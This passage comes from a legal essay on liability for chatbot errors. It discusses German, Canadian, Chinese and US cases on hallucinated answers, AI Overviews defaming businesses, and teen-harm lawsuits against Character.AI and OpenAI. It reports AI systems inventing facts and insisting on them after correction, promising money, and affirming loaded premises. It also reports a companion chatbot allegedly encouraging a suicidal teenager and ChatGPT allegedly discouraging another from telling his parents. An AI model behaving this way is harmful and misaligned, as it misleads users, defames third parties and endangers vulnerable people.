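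Aesthetify had mentioned the repair in a letter to the association, apparently to show that it had dealt with the problem. The court drew two conclusions from it:

- *Control.* The company had described the chatbot as largely autonomous. The judges replied that it had been able to stop the false answers without difficulty, so it had enough control over the system.
- *Precaution.* The judges added that the company would have lost even if the law had required a breach of duty. Since it was easy to prevent the answers after the complaint, the company could reasonably have done so before launch.

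The first conclusion is sound. The second, taken alone, relies on hindsight, because a word is much easier to filter once it is known to cause trouble. But the judges gave independent reasons why the company should have expected the question. People considering cosmetic procedures want to know how well qualified the doctor is, especially after years of media reports about botched operations. Aesthetify evidently understood this, since it advertised its other doctors' titles.

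American federal courts treat such evidence differently under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers later measures that would have made an earlier harm less likely. A claimant may not use them to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or the need for a warning. A court may still admit them for other purposes, such as proving control or the feasibility of a precaution, if the defendant disputes those points. Under this rule, the association could have used the filter to answer the claim that the chatbot was autonomous, but not to show that the company had been careless before launch. A defendant that admitted both that it had control and that a filter was feasible could probably keep the filter out of evidence.

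The rule has two traditional justifications. A repair is weak evidence of earlier carelessness, because careful people also learn from accidents. Defendants might also put off repairs if claimants could use them as proof of fault.

A calculation shows when the second reason matters. Let *k* be the cost of the repair, *F* the future losses it would prevent, *L* the amount at stake in the current lawsuit, and *a* the increase in the chance of losing that lawsuit if the court hears about the repair. A company that thinks only about money will repair at once if *F* is greater than *k* + *a* × *L*. Suppose a bakery's chatbot tells a customer that a cake contains no nuts, and the customer becomes seriously ill and sues for 500,000 dollars. If evidence of a new filter makes the bakery 10 percentage points more likely to lose, adding the filter has an expected cost of 50,000 dollars beyond the price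 of the software. Rule 407 removes most of that extra cost.

Many companies would fix the fault anyway, because a second sick customer would be worse for them than awkward evidence about the first. The rule also has limits that make delay risky. It doesn't exclude the original complaint, so a later victim can show that the bakery knew about the fault and left it in place. It also doesn't cover changes made before the harm in question, so if the bakery added a weak filter in May and another customer fell ill in June, that customer could use the filter as evidence.

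Rule 407 therefore encourages repair better than the approach in Hamm when a negligence claim puts a lot of money at stake. It would have changed little in Hamm itself, because the main ground for liability did not depend on care and the judges could have inferred control from the company's ability to switch the chatbot off. Aesthetify also made its repair promptly without any such protection, though it may never have considered how a court would use the repair.

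A company in Aesthetify's position has a more practical reason to hesitate, because a repair does not end the dispute. German courts presume that an infringer may repeat the infringement, and usually only an undertaking with a penalty removes that presumption. This makes some sense for chatbots, since a filter can disappear in the next update, but a deployer that cannot guarantee every answer risks the penalty by signing. If German courts gave some weight to a tested and documented repair, for instance when deciding who pays the costs, companies would have more reason to make one early.

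In *Moffatt*, tribunal member Rivers noted Air Canada's message about updating the chatbot but did not use it as proof of negligence. British Columbia's tribunal may accept evidence that a court would exclude, so another member could treat a similar message differently.

### Leading questions and the appeal

The judges in Hamm left open whether a company is also responsible for false answers that a user provokes with a loaded question. They did not need to decide this, because they found nothing loaded or suggestive in the questions put to Aesthetify's chatbot.

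That finding is debatable. The user's second question was about which specialist title the two doctors held, although they might not have held one. A receptionist would probably have corrected the user's assumption, but language models often accept false premises. A genuine patient could easily ask the same question after hearing a rumour, so the company should still be responsible for the answer. The case would be different if a user instructed the chatbot to call the doctors specialists and then took a screenshot, because nobody would have been misled and the answer would be evidence only of what the user had typed.

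A workable rule would depend on whether an ordinary customer might use the same words without trying to obtain a false answer. It would protect the clinic against customers who deliberately manipulate the chatbot, but not against those who are misinformed or phrase things badly.

The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because, according to CMS, the outcome depended on new legal questions about attributing a chatbot's false statements to the company. It is unclear whether an appeal has been filed. DLA Piper described the case in mid-June 2026 as already on appeal, but CMS reported only that an appeal was allowed. The Federal Court does not appear to have ruled.

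Under German procedure, a party normally has one month to appeal after receiving the full judgment, and that month begins no later than five months after the court announces its decision. So by mid-November 2026, either Aesthetify had appealed or the judgment had become final. If the case did reach the Federal Court, its judges could uphold the injunction but reject the comparison with contract software, or keep the comparison but limit what counts as sufficient control. Either change would matter more to other deployers than the result for the two doctors.

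### Questions a company can see coming

The two decisions create different obligations for a deployer.

| | *Moffatt* | Hamm |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | A customer who relied on the statement | A consumer association, among others |
| Financial loss | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Careful testing | Possible defence | No defence against an injunction |
| Correct information elsewhere on the website | Did not help | Did not help |
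| Consequence | One payment | Lasting ban on the statements, with possible fines |

Under the Canadian standard, a company should be able to show what it did to make its chatbot accurate, while under the German standard it has to prevent the false statement itself. Either standard gives a company reason to start with the questions its customers are most likely to ask.

Some false statements by customer chatbots are easy to predict. In a Swiss dispute described in Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026), a father asked the chatbot of GoMo, a mobile phone company, about roaming charges before his daughter went to France. The chatbot confused two pieces of information and told him her plan included up to three gigabytes of data. She used much less but still received a bill for 44 francs. GoMo offered to cancel the charge only if she moved to a plan that cost five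 francs more, and its parent company gave a refund after a consumer programme intervened. No court ruled on the case, but a phone company would struggle to argue that it had not expected questions about roaming.

The reasoning in Hamm suggests that a company can find such questions by looking at what it advertises about itself, because customers will ask its chatbot about those things. A clinic that promotes its doctors' qualifications should test questions about every doctor, including those without a title. An airline should test questions about the refund rules that apply before and after travel. Call-centre records and past complaints will supply more questions, along with the phrases customers use.

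Testing finds common errors much more reliably than rare ones. If a chatbot answers a question falsely with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false answer in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Twenty attempts have an 88% chance of revealing an error that occurs one time in ten, but only an 18% chance of revealing one that occurs one time in a hundred. The company would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding the rarer error. If ten patients a day asked about the doctors' titles, an error rate of 1% would produce a false answer about once every ten days.

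A company that ran 20 tests and corrected what it found might meet a standard of reasonable care, at least where a wrong answer does little harm. It could still face an injunction in Germany, where a single conversation was enough. For the most important questions, it would be safer not to let the model compose the facts. The clinic could keep a table of its doctors and their titles, and software could insert the relevant entry into the answer. If a doctor had no entry, the chatbot would pass the question to an employee instead of guessing. The table would also let the chatbot give correct information about the real specialists, which a ban on the word prevents.

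The error in *Moffatt* suggests another check that is easy to automate. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it. A second program could compare each answer with the linked page before the customer sees it, and withhold the answer if the two disagree. The program would sometimes make mistakes, but it would have a good chance of detecting that one text allowed claims after travel and the other did not. It would not help with an error on the page itself.

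A general warning that AI can make mistakes is a less dependable precaution, and neither company argued that it had displayed one. In a Canadian case, a specific and prominent notice might make it unreasonable to rely on the chatbot, since Rivers stressed that Moffatt had no reason to doubt it. Such a notice would probably help less in Germany, because the judges in Hamm did not accept that consumers discount what a chatbot tells them.

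Härting points out that companies will often learn of an infringement only from the chatbot's false answer, and advises them to act quickly. An employee should be able to switch off one topic without shutting down the whole chatbot, and should then test the correction with differently worded questions.

The injunction forbids the chatbot from falsely saying that the company's doctors are specialists, but does not require it to say that they are not. The judges said the association did not have to show the company how to comply, and noted that the company could change its advertising or the doctors could complete the training. Aesthetify chose neutral answers, which may be enough to avoid a fine. But German law also restricts withholding important information, and if a patient asks whether Dr. Rick is a specialist surgeon, the chatbot should say that he is not.

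## False statements by general-purpose AI services

A clinic can predict much of what patients will ask its chatbot, and it could keep a checked table of facts about its doctors. A general-purpose AI service, such as ChatGPT or the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, takes questions on any subject, so its operator cannot keep such a table for all of them.

The errors can also harm people who never used the service. If a journalist reads a false claim in a chatbot's answer that a radio host embezzled money, the host's reputation may suffer, although he saw no warning and accepted no terms of use. Contract law and negligent misrepresentation give him little protection, because they cover people who dealt with the company or relied on its statement. He has to use defamation law, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. German companies have a similar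 protection called the corporate personality right.

The operator may have defences that a shop lacks. The European Union's Digital Services Act protects companies that store content for their users, unless they know that the content is illegal and fail to act promptly. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for information that someone else provided. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that a search engine has to act only after a specific complaint about a violation that is clear at first glance. All three rules cover content that someone else wrote, and German courts disagree about whether an AI summary counts as such content.

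### An invented campus and a promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a user asked a Chinese AI app about university admissions, according to the Sixth Tone news report *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. The app invented a campus of a real university and kept insisting that it existed when the user objected. When he presented evidence, the app replied that it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about 14,400 US dollars) if its information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the app's developer there for 9,999 yuan.

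The court dismissed his claim, and neither side appealed. The court posted a summary on 29 December 2025 but had not published the judgment by February 2026. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, draws on that summary and dates the ruling to December, although some other accounts place it in January.

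The court first held that the promise did not bind the company. Under Chinese law only people and organisations can make a legally effective declaration of intent, so the app could not make a binding promise itself. The app was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had programmed it to offer compensation. The user also could not reasonably treat a text with such uncertain origins as the company's commitment.

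The point about reasonable belief is the most convincing of these. If a promise counted only when someone had programmed it, no shop would have to honour a discount its chatbot made up. Article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law would attribute the app's output to its operator and leave the user's belief as a separate question. The user would probably have lost on that question too, because nothing about a general information app suggests it can settle claims against its operator.

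The user also argued that the false information itself had wronged him. Chinese law makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, so the court had to decide whether the app was a product. It classified generative AI as a service, which meant the user had to prove fault. The court reasoned that generative AI has no standardised and stable measure of quality that anyone could inspect, and added that strict liability would burden providers and hold back innovation.

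The court found none. China's rules on generative AI require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but they do not require every answer to be right. CTILS describes three duties that the court derived for providers:

- review illegal and harmful content strictly;
- warn users prominently that answers may be wrong;
- use the industry's usual techniques, so that the service is at least as reliable as the market average.

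The company had put notices on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface. It had completed the required government security assessments and showed that it used several layers of safeguards. The court would expect more from services in fields such as health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

The claim also failed because the user had not shown any loss. According to Sixth Tone, the court noted that the false answer had not affected his later decisions. An applicant who had paid to travel to the invented campus would have had a stronger case for loss, but would still have had to prove fault.

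The market-average standard puts little pressure on providers if every leading model makes the same kind of mistake. A security assessment reveals little about how often a model gives false information, such as a nonexistent campus. The app's most avoidable failure was repeating its false answer after the user objected, but the court's reasons, as the lawyers summarise them, concern general accuracy. An operator cannot foresee every false answer, but it can make the system search again when a user disputes one and instruct it never to promise money on the operator's behalf.

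### A publisher accused of fraud

In the German cases, AI services made false statements about people and companies. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to searches for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop. Searching for both words produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps and changing its name to avoid identification, and advised readers what to do.

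The AI had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies, and the first, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. Eight days later, a search still produced similar text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that had a similar context.

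On 28 May 2026 LG München I, a regional court in Munich, granted most of the injunction the two companies wanted. It held Google directly responsible, without requiring proof of fault, because the overview was Google's own statement. The AI had rewritten and organised the search results in its own way and had added claims that appeared in none of them. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

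The judges then explained why the 2018 protection for search engines did not apply. A search engine cannot be expected to investigate what strangers have written on their websites, and the internet would be hard to use without search. Google, however, could compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone, and people can use the internet without overviews. The Digital Services Act's protection for hosts did not apply either, because Google was doing more than storing other people's content.

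The court was also concerned that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the accusations. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, a false claim that took some research to disprove could stay online.

Because the factual accusations were damaging, Google had to show that they were probably true, and critical customer reviews were not enough. Google could rely less on freedom of expression than a human critic could, because an opinion produced by an algorithm does not express anyone's conviction. The publisher lost on two points. An alleged link with a debt collection agency was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and another alleged statement was only an inference readers might draw.

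The judges left room for a milder rule under which Google would have to check an overview only after a complaint. Google would have lost under that rule too, because it had received a complaint and had not compared the text with its sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this part of the judgment may matter more to operators than the finding that overviews are Google's own statements. The milder rule is also easier to follow, because an operator's staff can look for one disputed sentence in the linked pages but cannot check millions of answers by hand.

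Security Management, a trade magazine, reported that Google would appeal. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) includes an added statement in which Google noted that the decision was not final and repeated that people could "dig deeper and verify". No appeal judgment appears to have followed. Because the case is a request for an interim injunction, it cannot go beyond Munich's higher regional court. The Federal Court of Justice could settle the question only in an ordinary lawsuit, so regional courts may keep disagreeing for some time.

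### Other German courts on the same question

A Berlin court took a different view of the same Google feature four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company objected that Google's AI listed cheap imitations when users asked for alternatives to the company's brands. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the claim. The court reasoned that a normally attentive user sees an AI Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. It also reasoned that Google did not need to distance itself from the text, and that the AI's answer depended only on what other people had published.

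The Berlin court applied a different legal test from the Munich court, because a company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication. Google could be responsible for a sentence without using a perfume brand to advertise anything. The perfume overviews also summarised comparisons that appeared on other websites, while the accusations in Munich appeared on none. The two rulings are therefore compatible, but the courts made conflicting assumptions about users. The Munich judges expected people to read an overview as a finished answer, and the Berlin judges expected them to recognise it as a summary of other people's claims.

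A Hamburg court had already held an operator responsible in September 2025. xAI's chatbot Grok has its own account on the social network X, where it replies to users in public. On 6 August, it listed Campact, a German campaigning organisation, among groups that depended on state funding, and wrote that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any. LG Hamburg (2025) ordered xAI to stop making the claim, holding that the company had adopted the chatbot's statements by presenting them on its account.

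The order gives only brief reasons, and xAI submitted nothing to show that the claim was true, so the court faced little opposition. But the judges noted that Grok described its own statements as based on facts, which would lead users to give them particular weight. A company that advertises its AI as truthful will find it harder to argue that nobody should have believed it. The error was also more serious because the post was public and remained available to anyone, while a private chat usually has one reader.

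On 10 September 2025, a court in Frankfurt ruled for Google in a case about an AI Overview on penis enlargement surgery. A group of doctors had objected to the overview, which described the hidden part of the organ as "severed and moved to the outside". Surgeons actually cut only the ligaments that hold it in place, and the overview explained this in the bullet points that followed. The court therefore found the overview "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*.

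The doctors relied on competition law, so they had to show that Google, as a dominant company, had unreasonably obstructed their business. The court accepted that a false AI overview could do this, especially on a medical subject. Reports differ on whether the court treated the overview as Google's own content. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* says the judges left the question open, while PPC Land reports that they refused to let Google dismiss the overview as other people's content.

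The Frankfurt and Munich decisions suggest that the placement of a correction matters. An explanation in the next few lines protected Google, but links that readers would have had to open did not.

### An accusation that its only reader disbelieved

American law makes it harder to win such a case, because the claimant has to prove fault. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of anything like this. He sued OpenAI in Georgia.

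On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three independent reasons according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

The first concerned whether a reasonable reader would take the answer as fact, which defamation requires. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that a reasonable reader "in [the journalist]'s position" could not have done so. Riehl had unusually good reason to doubt the answer. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, he sat on the foundation's board, had seen repeated warnings, and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. He also knew that its information predated the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false.

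Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a system it knew would make false statements. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because even a careful developer could not then run a language model. Walters had produced no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains as knowing that a statement was false or being aware that it was likely to be. OpenAI's expert described the company's precautions as industry-leading, and Walters offered no expert in reply.

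Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Goldman considers the lawsuit too weak for other courts to learn much from it, and he points out two problems with the ruling's reasoning. If general warnings are enough to keep a statement from being defamatory, nobody can win a case of this kind. And if industry practice determines what counts as reasonable care, a market leader such as OpenAI largely sets its own standard. Cason's decision is also a trial court ruling, so it does not bind other judges.

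### An accusation that customers apparently believed

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* could be a better test. In late 2024, customers of Wolf River, a solar energy contractor in Minnesota, began to cancel their contracts. The state had never sued Wolf River, but former customers had read in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, according to the company's account in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*.

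Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota court in March 2025 and put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge held that it had asked too late, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. That ruling decided only where the case would be heard, and no court appears to have ruled since on whether Google is liable.

If Wolf River can prove its account, two of the three grounds that protected OpenAI will be hard for Google to use. Customers who cancelled contracts evidently took the statement as fact, and the cancellations are a measurable loss. Wolf River would still have to prove fault. It might need to show only negligence if the court does not regard it as a public figure, but it should present evidence of what a careful operator would have done, which Walters failed to do. One obvious precaution would have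 been to compare the overview with its sources, as the Munich judges proposed.

### Whether a warning should protect the operator

The Hangzhou and Georgia courts counted warnings in the operator's favour. A warning gives users true and useful information, and someone who ignores it is partly responsible for what follows. Cason's concern about strict liability supports this view, because no known method removes every false statement from a model that answers questions on any subject.

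In a court filing reported in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters's lawyers responded by calling OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits to not knowing whether a story is true and then tells it anyway. Listeners may believe the story despite that admission.

Google made a related argument before the Munich Regional Court (LG München I), saying that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared readers of AI overviews to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. German publishers are liable for a headline that is complete in itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if people had to check every link.

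The Munich decision leaves open what effect a prominent warning would have. The overview's text contained no sign that it might be unreliable, and users had to click on a three-dot symbol for further explanation. A clear notice beside the accusation would have weakened one of the court's arguments but would not have answered the others, since the statement would still have been false and Google's own.

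None of these courts relied on measurements of what people believe when they read an AI answer. This gap is serious because the Berlin and Munich judges reached opposite conclusions about users of the same product within a week of each other. Researchers could get better evidence than a judge's impression by showing people an overview with and without a notice and asking whether they would buy from the company.

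It also matters who was harmed. The Chinese user had seen the notices himself, so it was fair to ask whether he should have relied on the answer. The Munich publisher could not protect itself that way, because the notice appeared on other people's screens. A warning helps the person described only if it makes readers doubt the statement. In a defamation case, it is therefore fairer to ask whether readers actually discounted what they read. Riehl did, and Wolf River's customers apparently did not. The same notice could reasonably protect the operator in one case but not in another.

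### What each view rewards

If a general warning is enough, the easiest response is to put one on every screen and keep proof of it. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, advises providers in China to keep dated versions of their on-screen warnings and terms of service. This is sensible preparation for a lawsuit, but it does not make the AI's answers more accurate.

A permanent notice is also a poor guide for readers, because it doesn't show which answers are wrong. The Decoder cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi in which 91% of Google's AI Overviews were correct, which leaves about 9 in 100 wrong. Suppose software could instead mark 20 of every 100 overviews as doubtful, including 7 of the 9 wrong ones. A marked overview would then have a 35% chance of being wrong, and an unmarked one a 2.5% chance. Readers would know which overviews to check, but an operator has no legal reason to build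 such software if courts give a permanent notice the same credit.

If courts assume that readers trust a fluent answer, the operator has to prevent the false statement or remove it. This gives operators a reason to check answers against their sources, but a strict check would also block many correct answers. Oumi also found that the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct answers. Out of 100 overviews, a rule that blocked every unsupported answer would therefore remove about 51 correct ones and at most 9 wrong ones.

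A strict check is not worthwhile for a question about the boiling point of water. It makes more sense for an answer that accuses a named person or company of fraud, because an error harms a third party and the reader loses little if the service replies that it found no reliable source. An operator could apply the check only to statements about crime, dishonesty, insolvency or professional misconduct. The software would first look for the company's name in each cited page. In the Munich case, this step would have shown that the first source was irrelevant.

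The strict view can also suppress true warnings. Since the operator may have to prove a damaging claim, its safest course is to say nothing negative about any business, including real swindlers. Grünecker raises a similar concern that treating every answer as the operator's own could encourage excessive filtering. A better answer would report what the sources contain, such as "Several reviews on this site complain about late deliveries." This would be closer to the kind of summary that the Berlin court described, and it would avoid the invented connection that decided the Munich case. Some risk would remain, because German law can also prohibit spreading someone else's false claim.

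A service also should not let the wording of a question determine its answer. Google's search box had suggested the word "scam", and the overview then affirmed it. A service should treat such a word as the topic of the question, not as evidence, and should begin with "Yes" only if a source about that particular company supports that answer.

After a complaint, the operator should record the false claim itself, for example that a publisher belongs to a certain group of companies, and test for that claim instead of the original wording. Google argued in Munich that its overview had changed, but the judges replied that the same claims could return because the system writes a new text for each search.

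## What companies change after a complaint, a lawsuit or a ruling

Companies rarely explain why they changed a product, so the evidence that legal pressure caused a change varies in strength. The best evidence is a company's own statement that a case prompted the change. A change that followed a case is weaker evidence, because the company may have planned it anyway or been responding to someone else. Sometimes no change is visible, but the company may still have made one, since it can rewrite a system prompt without telling anyone.

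In the disputes over wrong information, the changes companies made are most clearly linked to complaints. Air Canada spoke of updating its chatbot, and Aesthetify had its chatbot altered, long before either ruling. A reporter for the news site Ars Technica could not find a chatbot on Air Canada's website shortly after the tribunal's decision, but it could have been missing for other reasons. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change after it won the case brought by the radio host Mark Walters.

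Lawsuits over harm to young users offer a longer record, because two companies changed their products several times while the cases went on.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or invented personalities. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, recounts his mother's allegations about what followed. He became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and left the school basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. On 28 February 2024 he told the character that he could "come home right now", and the chatbot encouraged him to. He died by suicide moments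 later.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her claims included negligence and strict product liability, which requires no proof of fault. The defendants argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole lawsuit.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the death.

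Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions within the app". *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes her explanation that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University.

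*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, calls the line between design and expression illusory, because nobody can describe what is wrong with the app without describing what it does. A character that insists it is a real person could count as either design or expression. Goldman also argued that the government could not constitutionally require age checks online, so lacking them could not make an app defective. The US Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later by upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, though it did not rule on chatbots.

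Goldman also worried about the claim against Google, which Conway allowed on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app. If that theory succeeded, a developer that rents out a language model might be strictly liable for whatever a deployer builds with it. Engineers can best use the ruling as a list of design features that a jury might examine, of which age checks are the most concrete.

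The case never reached a jury. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed the defendants had settled with Garcia and in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. That period has passed, and there appears to be no report that anyone reopened it. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

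Other chatbot companies therefore don't know what the settlement cost or whether it required any change to the product. They can learn more from a settlement with a public authority. NPR's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety* (2026) describes a proposed agreement under which Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would pay American states $17 billion over ten years and make significant changes to how its platforms operate. Published terms like these are closer to a specification than Conway's ruling is, because they describe what the company must build.

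### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued on 26 August in *Raine v. OpenAI* (Raine and Raine, 2025), making seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block dangerous conversations and used it for copyrighted material but not for self-harm.

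OpenAI answered in November that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both sides could be right about the individual messages, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still continue a conversation it should have handled differently. The number of referrals is therefore weak evidence of whether the design was safe.

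The parents also used OpenAI's behaviour rules as evidence in the lawsuit. In an amended complaint in October 2025, they argued that OpenAI had weakened its protections before their son's death. They said the model was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm under guidelines from 2022, but was not supposed to end such conversations under the Model Spec of May 2024. OpenAI could reply that an abrupt refusal may leave a suicidal person more isolated. Still, publishing exact rules gives claimants a dated record of every change, and some lawyers may conclude that vaguer rules are legally safer.

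The table lists each company's main changes next to a related court event from the same day or earlier. It leaves out other lawsuits that families filed in the meantime.

| Change | Date | Related court event | Reason or context the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI adds safety features | 22 October 2024 | *Garcia* filed the same day | Linked to the changes in a message of condolence |
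| Character.AI announces a model for teenagers and parental controls | 12 December 2024 | Second lawsuit, days earlier | Less sensitive content for teenagers |
| Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | 29 October 2025 | *Garcia* ruling, five months earlier | Feedback from regulators, experts and parents |
| OpenAI lists planned safeguards | 26 August 2025 | *Raine* filed the same day | "Recent heartbreaking cases" |
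| OpenAI launches parental controls | 29 September 2025 | *Raine* filed 34 days earlier | Promised in the August post |
| OpenAI expands the Model Spec's mental health rules | 27 October 2025 | Amended *Raine* complaint, five days earlier | Work with mental health experts |
| OpenAI adds principles for under-18s to the Model Spec | 18 December 2025 | OpenAI's answer, 23 days earlier | Research on teenagers' development |
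| OpenAI begins worldwide rollout of age prediction | 20 January 2026 | OpenAI's answer, eight weeks earlier | Part of its plan for teenage safety |
| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | Order to coordinate 12 cases, ten days earlier | Few people still chose the model |

Only two of these nine entries come with a company statement that refers to a death or to harmful cases, and both statements date from the day a lawsuit was filed. Character.AI's blog post did not mention Setzer, but TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reports that the company pointed to the post when it offered condolences to his family. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* confirms that the changes came on the day of the lawsuit. Such features take more than a day to design and test, so both companies must have started work earlier,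 perhaps because they expected to be sued. OpenAI's post, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes, was mostly a list of improvements the company still hoped to make.

The changes of December 2024 are harder to attribute. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that Character.AI had developed the model for teenagers within the past month, so the work came after Garcia's lawsuit but probably before the second one. *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024) reports that the app would also direct users to a suicide prevention line if it detected references to self-harm.

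The ban on open-ended chat for minors was Character.AI's most drastic step, and it had several possible causes. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company credited regulators, safety experts and parents. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions pressure from lawmakers as well as the lawsuits. One day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to keep minors away from AI companions, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry in September. The lawsuits probably contributed to that political pressure, since Megan Garcia (2025) had testified before a Senate committee six weeks before the announcement.

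This record suggests that lawsuits change products mainly through their filing and the publicity around them. The companies made all nine changes before a court had decided who was to blame. Both might have made most of the changes without being sued. Character.AI's app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024, so at least one restriction came before the first lawsuit.

### Where the ChatGPT cases stand

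No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination means that one judge handles the preliminary questions for all the cases. The order of the Superior Court of California (2026) lists *Raine* beside cases from San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles. *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the claimants, says the cases concern GPT-4o, the model OpenAI withdrew in February 2026.

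Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that by July the number had grown to about two dozen, that the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years. A related federal case over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg continues separately from a state case over his killing of his mother (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

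Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main accusation as being that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Four new private lawsuits reached the San Francisco court the same day, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

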